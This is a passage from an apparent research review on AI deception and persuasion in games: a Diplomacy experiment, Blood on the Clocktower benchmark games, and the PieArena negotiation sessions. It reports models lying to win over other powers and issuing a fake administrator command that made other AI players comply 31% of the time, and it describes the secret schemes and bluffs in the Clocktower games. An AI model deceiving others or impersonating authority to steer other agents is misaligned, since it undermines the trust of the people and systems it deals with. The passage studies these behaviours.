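In another experiment, a model played Turkey when all the other powers considered it an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to win them over. Mistral-Small, another small open model, played the other powers. Lies improved another power's attitude to Turkey in 11% of attempts, while appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved little. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time, but would be useless against a person. The researchers measured the attitudes the recipients recorded, not their orders, so these rates are not comparable with CICERO's persuasion rates.

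Newer models seem considerably better at deception. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had AI models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. In this game, a secret evil team tries to mislead everyone else. He was impressed by the models' "brilliant secret schemes" and improvised bluffs, but saw limits in their long-term strategy. These games had no human players either, and the rules assign everyone to a team, so nobody has to build an alliance with a rival.

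In *PieArena* (2026), students completed 89 sessions of one bargaining exercise and 55 of another with language-model agents, and reached a deal in about 92% of them. But a deal doesn't show that the student trusted the agent or would want to negotiate with it again. O'Neill and colleagues' measures have the same limit, because they cover what players agreed to and did, not what they thought of their opponents.

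No published study appears to have had people play a full game of Diplomacy with a model newer than CICERO and then surveyed them about it, as the 24-game study did with CICERO.
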